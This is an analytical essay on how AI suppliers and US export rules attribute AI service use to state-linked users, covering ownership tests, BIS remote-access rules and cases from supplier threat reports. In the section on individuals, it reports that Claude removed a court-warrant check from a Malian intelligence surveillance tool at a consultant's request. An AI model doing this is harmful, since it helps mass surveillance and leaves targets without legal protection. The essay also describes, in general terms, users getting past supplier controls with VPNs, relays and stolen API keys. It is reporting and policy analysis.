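# Attributing AI service use to state-linked end users beyond corporate ownership

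## Who counts as a state-linked user of an AI service

An AI service is the remote use of an artificial intelligence model, or of the computing power that runs one. The customer sends text, images or code over a network and gets back an answer, a classification or a working program, while the model and the chips stay in the supplier's data centre. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) uses the phrase "AI as a Service" for a common form, in which organisations offer ready-to-use components that other companies build into their own applications, often without seeing how the underlying model works. Chatbot subscriptions and rented processors on which a firm runs its own model are both AI services, but a model that the firm downloads and runs on its own machines is not.

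A state-linked end user is a person or body that uses an AI service for a state, friendly or hostile, whether or not the state owns that body. Attribution means deciding, from what a supplier or a government can observe, whether a particular user is state-linked. In July 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts of up to $200 million each with four American AI companies, as Harris and Cho recount in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. The department's analysts are state-linked users, and they are easy to identify because the department signs in its own name. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, describes users who are state-linked in the same sense but harder to identify. They worked in or for Iranian state propaganda bodies and signed up with foreign phone numbers and through VPNs, which hide where a connection comes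 from.

Suppliers want attribution first of all because some of them refuse service to whole countries, which they can't enforce without knowing who is behind an account. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its refusal to companies more than 50 percent owned by entities from those countries. Licensing officials have a similar worry about chips. A US licence for chip exports to China, published in the Federal Register (2026), requires the final recipient to run know-your-customer checks, which establish who a customer is and whom it serves, so that unauthorised parties can't use the chips remotely. Investigators who break up hacking and propaganda campaigns also need attribution. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, noted in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that such campaigns seldom stay on one platform and sometimes use several AI models, so each supplier sees only part of a campaign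 and has to know whom to warn. Defence analysts want to estimate what a military gains from AI. Anthropic tries to measure "uplift", the extra speed, scale and depth that an actor gets from the model. One of its cases is a suite of about 16 electronic-warfare modules by a researcher whom it linked to China's Academy of Military Sciences, and without that link the case would be little evidence of what the Chinese military gains.

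### The access chain

Several parties usually stand between the company that trains a model and the person who benefits from its answers. The full access chain consists of the developer, cloud platform, reseller, account holder, operator and beneficiary, though many chains lack one or two of these.

Suppose an insurer hires a forty-person software firm to build a tool for reading damage claims. The firm opens an account with AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and picks a Claude model from Amazon Bedrock, the AWS catalogue of models. Most models in the catalogue have been available immediately since October 2025, as AWS announced in *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025), but Anthropic's still require a one-time form. According to AWS's *Request access to models*, the form asks for the company's name, website and industry, the intended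 use, and a code for whether the users will be internal, external or both. Access follows immediately, and a form from the organisation's main account covers every account beneath it.

The form has no field for the client. The firm may mention the insurer in its description of the use, which can run to 8,192 characters, or it may write only "document processing". AWS does not require the form at all for a newer technical route to the same models. Anthropic explains in *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* that AWS runs the machines on this route, that Anthropic's staff have no access to them, and that Amazon Bedrock's terms govern the data. Customers with sensitive work want this arrangement, but it also makes it hard for Anthropic to find out who is using its models.

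In this example Anthropic is the developer, AWS the cloud platform and the software firm the account holder. The firm's engineers are the operators while they build and test the tool, and the insurer's claims staff are the operators once it is running. The insurer is the beneficiary, the party the results ultimately serve. No single party has the complete picture. AWS has the account and the payment details, the software firm knows its client, and only the insurer knows what it does with the processed claims. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, though it divides the chain slightly differently, into developer, deployer, user and recipient.

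If the insurer were an interior ministry and the damage claims were asylum files, the software firm's name, website, industry and payment card would all stay the same.

Each link in the supply chain is a role, and one organisation can fill several. OpenAI is a research lab, sells models to other firms and operates its own chatbot (*Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, 2026), so the chain to a person who subscribes to ChatGPT directly is very short. Resellers make it longer. Anthropic found that one account, registered to a randomly generated email address, was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers. Governments on both sides dislike resellers. China's Ministry of State Security published a warning about "AI relay stations", businesses that bundle access to many models, as MLex reported in *China turns AI scrutiny to gateways connecting users to models* (2026).

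### Who holds the account, who operates it, who benefits

"Who is the user?" covers at least three separate questions: whose name is on the account, who gives the model its instructions, and whom the results serve. For a student with a chatbot subscription, the answer to all three is the same person, which is probably why people often treat them as one question.

When an account is stolen, the account holder and the person using it are different people. Software usually reaches a model with an API key, which works like a password, and criminals collect these keys from badly secured websites and apps. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys, rotating among them so that the traffic blended in with that of the rightful owners. A supplier that looked only at the names on the accounts would have blamed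 the victims. The holder and the user also differed in the relay case above, although nothing was stolen from the account holder. The relay held the account, and one of its customers spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses (the family that includes smallpox) at a state-associated laboratory. Neither the registration nor the relay's other customers had any connection to that laboratory.

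In Mali, the account holder and the operator were the same person, probably an independent consultant in Bamako. This person used Claude to engineer a surveillance platform covering roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. According to Anthropic, the beneficiary was the country's state intelligence service. Even a thorough identity check would have identified only the subscriber, not the intelligence service.

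Sometimes the third question remains unanswered even when the second has a reasonable answer. In an earlier case, a user asked ChatGPT to write a proposal for a tool that would compare transport bookings with police records and flag the travel of "Uyghur-related" people. OpenAI later attributed the request to Chinese government entities but could not confirm whether any of them had used the tool, or what technology it would have run on.

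Only the third question settles whether someone is a state-linked end user, because the definition requires use *for* a state. The first two provide evidence for answering it. An intelligence officer is not a state-linked user while planning a family holiday on a private subscription, but the consultant in Bamako was one despite having no government post.

### A ladder of state links

Users can be ranked by how closely they are tied to a state, from the closest tie to none: state organ, state-owned company, state-controlled company, contractor, independent firm with state funding, and private firm with no tie. This ranking does not measure how much the state gains.

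State organs include ministries, police forces, armies and intelligence services. When their staff use an AI service in the course of their duties, the state is using it, and no further link needs to be shown. For example, Anthropic banned a local Chinese state security bureau that used Claude to produce daily briefings on overseas dissidents and then wrote up the routine as a manual. But use by a state organ is not necessarily secret, harmful or against the supplier's terms, as the Pentagon contracts show.

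A state can appoint the managers of a company it owns and give them orders, but at most such companies, AI use on most days doesn't carry out those orders. A national railway that answers timetable questions with a chatbot, for example, is doing its ordinary business. At other state-owned companies, the ordinary business itself carries out the state's purpose. An employee of a Russian state-owned broadcaster used Claude to turn material from newswires, the foreign intelligence service and the Defence Ministry into captions and voiceover scripts, at least one of which went to air.

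A state can also control a company in which it holds a minority of the shares, or none, for example through a right to name the chief executive or veto the budget. Such a right gives it much the same power as an owner, but is harder for outsiders to notice because the share register doesn't show it. The legal definition of control varies. As with ownership, having the power to direct a company doesn't prove that the state has used it.

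A contractor is as state-linked as a ministry when it does paid work for the state, but not when it serves other customers, so the link belongs to the work more than to the firm. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts that probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments among its clients. The team posed as Americans and complained online about data centres and electricity prices. It can be hard to tell a contractor from the organ it works for. Anthropic judged, with low confidence, that a China-based operator who tried to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria was a contractor for state security rather than a state security organ. It was more confident that the operator was linked to the Chinese government.

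State funding is weaker evidence of a state link than a contract, because a contractor must deliver a product to the state. The holder of a research grant, or a start-up with a state fund among its investors, may have to deliver little more than a progress report. Funding implies that some official wanted the work done, but not that officials direct it or receive the results. Anthropic found a small team in Russia writing software for a swarm of attack drones, and judged it to be freelancers and not a state entity. The team claimed funding from the Defence Ministry and two state technology programmes, but Anthropic could not verify this. Eight of the team's nine accounts did only ordinary freelance work. If the funding claim is true, the ninth account may belong in the contractor category.

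A private firm has no state tie if, beyond paying taxes and obeying the law, it has no dealings with the state that bear on its use of AI. Nearly all users belong in this category, including some whose output would please a government. One person in Kenya produced batches of fifty posts praising the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity tariffs, and used the same routine for retail brands. Anthropic thought it plausible that the political work was aligned with the ruling coalition, but found no evidence of government involvement. It reached the same finding about a network of some 70 fake news sites that had published 318 articles on the Democratic Republic of Congo, most of them favourable to the government there. Agreeing with a government is not a tie to it. However, a finding of no evidence reflects only what one supplier could see, and a careful intermediary working for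 a state would also leave no evidence for the supplier to find.

The consultant in Mali was only a contractor, but gave a security service a tool for monitoring a whole country. A state gains far more from such a tool than from its railway's chatbot. A supplier that checked users in order of their formal ties to the state, and stopped at state-owned companies, would therefore miss some of the uses that benefit states most.

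A finding can be useful without establishing exactly how a user is linked to the state. OpenAI banned a second group of accounts whose prompts were full of the vocabulary of China's public security system. One user in the group called the accounts they ran a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated commenters. OpenAI could not establish which institution, if any, the users worked for. Another of Anthropic's cases concerns a specification for an anti-torpedo system. Anthropic thought the user was associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer that was writing it for the navy, but could not name the manufacturer, which might be state-owned, state-controlled or a private contractor. The navy is the intended beneficiary whichever it is, and that may be enough for an estimate of military gain.

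### Nationality is a separate fact

A person's citizenship and the country where a company has its headquarters are easy to look up, so they are tempting substitutes for the state link. The US government used citizenship this way in June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order also applied to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic responded by switching the models off for everyone. Harris and Cho note that the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

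Such a rule is a poor test for state links. It excludes the company's own foreign engineers, whose citizenship doesn't show whom they work for, and admits an American citizen under contract to a foreign intelligence service. Checking a company for ties to its home government can also mean looking at the wrong state. Anthropic traced one surveillance platform to a vendor that appears to be Israeli and Singaporean, and thought its customers were probably in the Gulf. An Istanbul company sold an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysian voters and pursued a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without getting it.

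A harder case is a hacking group in the Chinese city of Changsha. Anthropic identified two of its members as undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another. The group mapped foreign government networks and collected material that matched the priorities of state intelligence. Anthropic calls the work espionage but does not name a state body behind it. The group also targeted more than a dozen Chinese companies, odd targets for a foreign intelligence service. The students may have been working for the state, hoping to, or building a portfolio for job interviews, and their nationality doesn't help determine which.

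The best argument for giving weight to a company's headquarters is that its home government may be able to force it to cooperate. Anthropic argued in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that companies controlled by countries like China face legal requirements to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that these are hard to resist wherever the companies operate and whatever their staff prefer. This is a serious concern because outsiders would rarely see such a demand. The US Department of Homeland Security reasoned similarly about a supplier when it barred the Chinese AI company DeepSeek from civilian agencies' systems, partly because Chinese authorities could gain access to the company's infrastructure. The Chinese foreign ministry replied that Washington was overstretching the concept of national security, as Boston 25 News reported in *China defends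 DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*.

But both arguments rest on what a government could compel a company to do. If that power made a company the government's agent, every company in the country would be one, and the ladder would no longer separate degrees of state linkage. China is also not the only country with this power. Anthropic complied with the Commerce Department's order on the day it came. Earlier that year, it had refused to drop its limits on the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the Defense Department had labelled it a supply-chain risk, and the company had gone to court, with mixed results. On that record, it would be strange to call Anthropic an agent of the US government or to say that the government has no hold on it. The power to compel is better treated as a reason to expect that a private firm could become state-linked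 at short notice, and to weigh what it would have to hand over if it did.

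## How ownership tests work

Rules about foreign customers usually use ownership to address concerns about governments because a sales department can check it. Shareholdings are numerical, many countries keep registers of shareholders, and different people adding up the same shareholdings get the same total. Several American rules work this way, and Anthropic also applies an ownership rule to its customers. These rules start from different facts and count ownership differently, so a company can pass some and fail others.

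### The ultimate-parent test

A customer's ultimate parent is the company at the top of its chain of corporate ownership. Exporters of advanced AI chips have had to identify it since 17 November 2023, when *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued the rule.

The exporter first checks where the customer is headquartered. If that is Macau or one of the 22 countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the regulations, which includes China, Russia and Iran), the sale needs a licence. Otherwise, the exporter follows the chain of owners up to the last company and applies the same test to its headquarters. The test doesn't involve calculating ownership percentages, and it applies wherever outside the United States the chips are going. A Lisbon subsidiary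 of a company in Hangzhou can't receive servers in Porto without a licence, but it would pass the test if its parent were in Osaka.

In practice, a licence requirement comes close to a ban. Officials presume denial for most of these applications and judge only certain lower-performance chips for China case by case, according to *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman.

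For a year, exporters had reason to doubt that the test still applied. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for licensing chip exports worldwide, absorbed the requirement for the most powerful chips. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the plan's new requirements, but it was unclear whether the older one was still in force. Quartz (2026) described the practical question as whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries like Malaysia could get high-end processors there. On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated that the 2023 requirement still applied, wherever the customer itself was located. Data centre operators acting in good faith could keep using the chips they already had "until further notice".

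The BIS guidance sets no ownership percentage and gives no method for identifying a parent. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the covered companies as subsidiaries, and the parent is clear when each company wholly owns the next. If a customer's largest shareholder holds 40 percent, the exporter has to decide whether that shareholder is the parent or the customer is its own ultimate parent.

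### The 50 percent rule and the Affiliates Rule

The Treasury Department's test starts from a list of sanctioned people and companies instead of from countries. Its Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes the list and calls those on it blocked persons. Americans may not deal with a blocked person and must freeze any property they hold that belongs to one. Because a blocked person could otherwise trade through an unlisted subsidiary, OFAC also treats a company as blocked when blocked persons own 50 percent or more of it, directly or indirectly, alone or together.

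BIS adopted this rule in September 2025 for its own Entity List, the list of foreign parties to whom exports need a licence. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) calls it the Affiliates Rule. Before September 2025, a listing covered a company's branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries. BIS had to list each subsidiary by name, and it feared that listed companies would set up new ones.

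The exporter adds up the shares that listed parties hold in a company. If the total reaches 50 percent, the exporter treats the company as though it were on the list, then repeats the calculation one level down the chain, counting the newly covered company's whole stake. In BIS's own example, listed company A owns 35 percent of company C and listed company B owns 15 percent, for a total of 50 percent, so C is covered. C owns half of company D, so D is covered as well, even though multiplying the shares along the chain gives A and B together only a quarter of D.

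Exports to a covered company need the same licence as exports to its listed owner. If its listed owners face different terms, the strictest apply, however small the share held by the owner that faces them. In the example, C is under A's terms because they are stricter than B's, and it would still be under them if A held 15 percent and B held 35 percent.

Exporters often can't find the percentage, and BIS wrote a separate warning for such cases, called Red Flag 29. An exporter who knows that a listed party holds a stake, but not how large it is, must find out, apply for a licence or identify an exception before shipping. Liability is strict, so an exporter who gets the ownership wrong in good faith still breaks the rule. BIS admitted that this research would take longer than checking names against a list, particularly for privately held companies, but argued that firms were already doing it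 for the Treasury's rule. It expected the Entity List part of the change to add about 170 licence applications a year. That is a small number for such a broad rule, perhaps because many exporters would rather drop a doubtful customer than apply.

Control without enough ownership does not bring a foreign company under the BIS rule. For example, a company is not covered just because a listed party fills its board and owns 40 percent of it, according to a National Law Review article (2026). The rule also excludes US companies, whoever owns them. BIS said that large minority stakes and shared directors are red flags that call for more inquiry before a sale. It kept the power to list by name an affiliate below the 50 percent threshold, and invited comments on whether that threshold was too high.

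The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks, from 29 September 2025 until a notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended it from 10 November. In exchange, China suspended its export restrictions on rare earth minerals. In November 2026 BIS extended the rule's suspension until 10 January 2027, to match the new end date of the two governments' trade truce. The rule will take effect again then unless BIS acts again.

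Lawyers disagree about what exporters must do while the rule is suspended. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) advises that the duty under Red Flag 29 continues regardless. This advice is hard to reconcile with the stay, which covers the rule's amendments to part 732 of the regulations, where BIS added Red Flag 29. The general duty to investigate suspicious facts about a customer predates the Affiliates Rule and still applies.

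The suspension has no effect on the Treasury's rule. OFAC has also never treated the 50 percent threshold as the only test. In an August 2014 answer, it warned Americans not to enter into contracts signed by a blocked individual, even if that person signed for a company that is not blocked. Its later guidance on evasion tells companies to look past legal formalities to "underlying practical and economic realities". Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* concludes that the rule is now a minimum for a company's checks.

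### The arithmetic on one firm

Suppose the founders of a Singapore firm own 55 percent of it, an investment fund owns 30 percent, and Company M owns 15 percent. Company L owns 60 percent of the fund. L and M are both headquartered in China and on the Entity List. Suppose also that the Affiliates Rule is back in force.

L owns 60 percent of the fund, so the fund is covered and its full 30 percent stake in the firm counts. M's 15 percent brings the total to 45 percent, so the firm is not covered. The firm also passes the ultimate-parent test, because it has no parent company. The look-through share, meaning the part of the firm's profits that would eventually reach L and M, is lower. L's part is 18 percent (60 percent of 30), and M's 15 brings the total to 33 percent.

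Small changes in the shareholdings move the two figures very differently.

| Shareholdings | Counted share | Look-through share | "50 percent or more" | "More than 50 percent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 45% | 33% | clear | clear |
| M buys 5 more points from the founders | 50% | 38% | caught | clear |
| M stays at 15%, L's stake in the fund falls to 49% | 15% | 29.7% | clear | clear |

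In the second row, M's purchase brings the listed shareholders' total to exactly 50 percent. The BIS rule would cover the firm, and so would the Treasury's if L and M were also on the Treasury's list, but a supplier's "more than 50 percent" rule would not. The founders hold the other half, so neither side can outvote the other. Whether such a deadlocked company belongs to its listed shareholders is debatable, and the two wordings lead to different results.

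In the third row, L sells 11 points of the fund and the counted share falls by 30 points, although L and M's claim on the firm's profits has barely changed. This happens because the method approximates control. Whoever owns half of a fund can probably steer it, so BIS counts the fund's whole stake. Below half, BIS counts none of it, as if L had no influence. The method can also overcount in a longer chain. If a listed company owns half of a first company, which owns half of a second, which owns half of a third, the third is covered on a look-through share of 12.5 percent. But a company that belongs entirely to a fund in which L has 49 percent is not covered.

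Missing ownership information matters only when it could bring the total up to the threshold. If the fund refuses to disclose its investors, the firm in the first row still falls below it, because its total can't exceed 45 percent (30 plus 15). In the second row, the total is either 20 or 50 percent, depending on a number the exporter doesn't have. BIS wrote Red Flag 29 for this situation.

### The remote access rule

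For most of the period since 2023, a company that failed the ultimate-parent test could still rent the chips it was not allowed to buy. BIS had decided in 2009 that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014 (The Legal 500, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). Data centres in Southeast Asia rented more and more capacity to Chinese customers. Business Standard (2026), citing Nikkei Asia, reported a projection by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. The 2027 figure will be too high if the rule that BIS has since issued works.

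That rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, took effect on 19 November 2026. The licence requirement still applies to chips and servers, but it now depends on who will use them remotely. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows the data centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies that fail the ultimate-parent test.

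The threshold is 12 million "aggregate TPP", which is the total processing performance (TPP) of all the chips added together. BIS calculates each chip's TPP as twice its peak rate of multiply-and-add operations times the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 or H200, the company's leading data centre chips in 2023 and 2024, has a TPP of 15,832. According to an article by lawyers in the National Law Review (2026), it takes 758 of these chips to exceed the threshold, or 223 of the newer B300. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive more than twice as much aggregate TPP in a year without a licence.

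According to WilmerHale's reading of the rule in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS adds up what all the covered companies receive. Three Chinese companies that each rent 300 H100s from the same data centre would therefore together put it over the limit, at about 14.2 million, though each alone would use less than 5 million. BIS also counts separate data centres as one if their networks let them share work as a single pool, even if the link is purely digital. An operator with 400 chips in each of two connected buildings has 800 under the rule.

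The rule covers computing power provided "to or for" the restricted companies. The word "for" is the one part of the rule that depends on who benefits rather than on who owns the customer. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS applies the rule to a customer outside the embargoed countries that trains AI models for a company inside them, or supplies models to one. Suppose the Singapore firm rents 800 H100s, or about 12.7 million TPP. It isn't a covered customer, because its founders hold a majority and it has no parent company. If it uses the chips to train a model for L, though, the chips still count.

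Suppliers can't excuse themselves by claiming they didn't know, because "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. BIS expects a chip seller to obtain the data centre's know-your-customer information and be able to provide it. That information must show whether any customer is under the "direct or indirect ownership or control" of persons in Macau or an embargoed country. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew, and the seller must resolve the doubt before shipping.

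Whether a licence is required depends on headquarters and the ultimate parent, but these checks cover any ownership or control, and extend to individuals as well as companies. Law firms disagree on whether the licence requirement also covers ownership or control. Holland & Knight thinks that BIS appears to be stretching "ultimate parent" to include control. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) goes further and describes the requirement itself as covering entities that people in those countries own or control. Others, including A&O Shearman, describe the requirement in terms of headquarters and ultimate parent, and treat ownership and control as matters for the checks.

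The two readings would give different results for the Singapore firm if its founders lived in Shenzhen. People in China would then own 55 percent of it, which would make it a covered customer on Jones Day's reading. On the narrower reading, the data centre would record the founders' address, but their residence would not trigger a licence requirement for the chips. The wording that the law firms quote from the rule favours the narrower reading, since the licence requirement mentions only headquarters and the ultimate parent. But BIS wanted the checks to stop companies from escaping through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs", which favours the wider reading. Comments on the rule are open until 19 January 2027, and exporters will presumably ask BIS which reading is correct.

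BIS also announced a new reading of its 2023 rule, which applies to chips exported "for an entity" that fails the ultimate-parent test. BIS now says this phrase always covered a data centre whose "exclusive or primary" remote user is such a company, and defines primary as more than half of the total computing power. This percentage measures use, and share ownership matters only for identifying the user. The two limits cover different data centres. If a site with 500 H100s rents 300 of them to one Chinese company, the rental is far below the new threshold of 12 million TPP, but the company uses 60 percent of the site, so the older rule applies. If a site with 10,000 H100s rents 1,000 to the same company, the company uses only a tenth of the site, but the rental totals 15.8 million TPP and exceeds the new threshold.

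BIS told companies that had broken the 2023 rule on this reading to report themselves. The National Law Review's lawyers say this makes the ban retroactive, and a company that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions has some reason to complain. BIS can answer that those opinions covered computing services, while the 2023 rule covers chips. WilmerHale raises a larger doubt about whether BIS has the legal authority for all of the new rule. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it power over cloud access, but Congress has not passed it. That support may mean BIS lacks the power, although agencies also seek laws just to settle a dispute.

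An operator can also need a licence after the chips have arrived, because BIS treats it as a new transfer when a data centre begins to serve restricted companies above the threshold. Operators who already provided a "significant" volume before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS did not define "significant", though most lawyers assume it means the 12 million. An exception covers computing power that serves only "commercial recommender systems", the tools that rank products or posts for shoppers and social media users. It doesn't extend to systems that generate text, images or software.

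Under the rule, a customer's ultimate parent can also work in its favour. Because BIS considers the risk of diversion too high in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, shipments of advanced chips there now need a licence unless the buyer has a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent and the seller sends BIS a monthly report. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the report must name the parties' ultimate parents. The invented firm passes every ownership test in its original form, but its supplier still needs a licence to ship it even one advanced chip, because it is in Singapore and has no American parent.

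### Anthropic's rule for its own customers

The remote access rule restricts exports, and lawyers writing in the National Law Review conclude that its text does not cover computing power rented from data centres in the United States. Commerce can restrict a model directly, as it did with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for part of June 2026, but that order depended on the user's citizenship, not on ownership. Sanctions aside, the supplier mostly decides whether a Chinese-owned company may use a model that runs in the United States.

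Under its September 2025 policy, Anthropic refuses service to organisations whose ownership subjects them to control from a place where it does not sell. This "includes" organisations more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there, so majority ownership is sufficient for refusal but not necessary. Anthropic starts from a list of places, whereas the Treasury starts from a list of names. Anthropic would therefore refuse a Dublin subsidiary of a Chinese toy maker even if no government had ever sanctioned the toy maker.

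The majority clause does not cover the Singapore firm. The shares of L and M total at most 45 percent in the original version and exactly 50 percent after M's purchase, and the clause requires more than 50. It counts only shares owned by companies, so the founders' 55 percent would not count even if they lived in Shenzhen. It is less clear whether the control clause covers the firm, because Anthropic's announcement does not say how much influence amounts to control. A majority held by founders in China probably would, but a 45 percent minority split between two shareholders probably would not.

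Anthropic updated its policy on 12 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026), people and businesses in unsupported areas are ineligible, and so are companies elsewhere that someone in those areas controls. Anthropic may ask for a government identity document and a selfie if a user connects from an unsupported area or resells access without permission. The results so far look uneven. One subscriber said a Chinese passport had passed review but Anthropic later withdrew access, while others kept their accounts after similar checks.

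Some of these decisions may rest on facts that the users left out. But a passport is evidence of identity and citizenship, while the policy depends on where a person is and who controls the company. To check ownership, Anthropic would need a share register, or at least an honest answer from the customer. By 12 November it had not said how many accounts it had checked or closed.

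## What ownership tests miss and what they catch by mistake

A supplier with a complete and accurate share register for every customer could apply the ultimate-parent test and the 50 percent rule correctly and still not know which customers were working for a state. People and companies come to work for states through contracts, salaries, orders and resales, none of which changes who owns the shares. So the tests miss contractors, individuals, public bodies with no corporate parent, newly formed companies, and the account holder's own customers.

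The ultimate-parent test covers chip exports, not chatbot accounts, so OpenAI and Anthropic had no duty to run it on the users described below. Applying it to those users shows how much the companies would have learned from knowing who the parent was.

### Contractors

The users who posed as Americans complaining about data centres are the clearest case of a contractor. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) reports that they wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, asked for comments in English and Chinese, and connected through VPNs because OpenAI doesn't allow access from China. They also used a genuine article in a regional newspaper to request comic strips about a power grid operator's auctions to buy guarantees of future supply. They wanted the strips to blame data centres for the rising price and say that households would end up paying it. Accounts on X that were probably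 fake then posted the strips next to links to real news stories.

The same users also tried to reach a Chinese-speaking audience. They collected public information about Li Ying, a dissident known online as "Teacher Li", and asked ChatGPT for insulting comments about him, but it refused to write the personal attacks. Posing as immigrants, students, mothers and investors in the United States, they drafted messages to a YouTuber that encouraged a former Chinese police officer to talk about the failures of American policy. They also had ChatGPT polish their work reports, including one about building believable Facebook accounts and keeping spares in case Facebook closed some. OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts.

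OpenAI called the link to a private company with provincial government clients only "likely". It did not name the company or the provinces, or explain how it made the connection, so outsiders have to take the finding on trust.

At sign-up, the accounts would have seemed to OpenAI to be outside China. Users who hide their country are unlikely to name their employer, so OpenAI would have had no company to trace. The accounts pass both the ultimate-parent test and the 50 percent rule because there is no parent to identify and there are no shares to add up.

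If OpenAI had known the company's name from the start, the ultimate-parent test would have flagged it for being based in China. The test would have flagged any other company based there too, so the result would not have shown a link to the provincial governments. The 50 percent rule would still have cleared the company unless listed parties held at least half of its shares, and nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that they did. The provincial governments were clients, and a client can supply most of a company's income and direct its staff's work without owning any of it. If the company moved its headquarters to Singapore and kept its founders and contracts, it would pass both tests under its own name.

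Contractors can also come from a different country than the state they serve. Anthropic traced the network of fake news sites that had favoured the Congolese government to LKM Company, a French advertising agency that changed its political line to suit whoever was paying. Anthropic found signs that one or more customers had a stake in Congo's conflict with Rwanda, but could not confirm who they were. LKM would pass an ownership test whether its customer was a government, a mining company or a wealthy private supporter.

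### Individuals

When a contractor is a company, there is at least a registration to look up. But as far as Anthropic could tell, the consultant in Bamako who built a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service was an independent individual with a single subscription.

The system was called Lakana 360, and its customer was the Agence Nationale de la Sécurité d'État (ANSE). Its lower layer collected call records, text messages and voice calls from the country's mobile networks. The layers above it could recognise people by voice when they changed SIM cards, flag people who used encryption or a VPN, infer secret meetings, and match a phone's owner with the national biometric register. Another component wrote an intelligence dossier on any phone number an officer entered.

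Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the dossier component, which became a "national pipeline" with the check off by default and the data kept indefinitely. Anthropic notes that the US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists.

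In this case, Claude designed and wrote software but did not analyse the dossiers. The finished platform ran on local machines with other AI models, so Anthropic's ban ended the engineering help the consultant got from Claude but not the surveillance. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) makes the same point.

The consultant had no parent company, so the ultimate-parent test depends on the consultant's own location. If Mali isn't under a US arms embargo, the result is "clear". An embargo would change the result, but it would also change it for people in Mali with no link to the state. The 50 percent rule also returns "clear", since a person has no shareholders. It would do so even if ANSE were on the Entity List, because the rule covers ownership and ANSE only hired the consultant.

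Individuals probably matter more now than they did when the ownership rules took shape. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that single government employees and contractors were automating work that once took teams of analysts. Anthropic sells the tool and has some interest in having it seen as powerful, but the Mali case supports Klein's claim. A state that needed forty engineers for a national interception system would once have had to hire a firm. One person with a subscription leaves much less to check than a firm with a registration, a payroll and perhaps a parent company.

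Governments friendly to Washington also work this way. Anthropic linked one account, with high confidence, to officials of the United Arab Emirates. Its user ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one. The user also wrote testimony, which was not to mention the Emirates, for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. A test that starts from a list of distrusted countries would clear this user, and would clear the officials even if they had signed up in their own names.

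### Ministries, police forces and universities

Ministries, police forces and public universities have no shareholders, so there is no chain of owners to follow. The BIS test checks the customer's own headquarters first, so a Chinese ministry fails on its address alone, as long as it gives that address.

Ownership tests would generally miss the state-linked users that turned up on Claude. Anthropic banned an account that it associated with a municipal cyber police unit in China. The unit used Claude to query a government surveillance database and produce daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. A linked account belonged to a police academy student, who picked out ten private citizens for "control", a term that covers coercive questioning and close monitoring. The electronic-warfare researcher whom Anthropic linked to the Academy of Military Sciences is a similar case, since the academy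 belongs to an army, not a holding company. According to The Straits Times' *Weapons, spying and cyber operations*, Anthropic made that link from account information. China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of Anthropic's report and opposed smears against the country.

Another reason the 50 percent rule works badly on public bodies is that it extends a listing down through shareholdings, and government departments don't hold shares in one another. If BIS lists one military university, a second university under the same command isn't covered until BIS lists it too, even if the two freely exchange staff and results. The Affiliates Rule was meant to end this one-by-one listing for companies.

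### Customers of the customer

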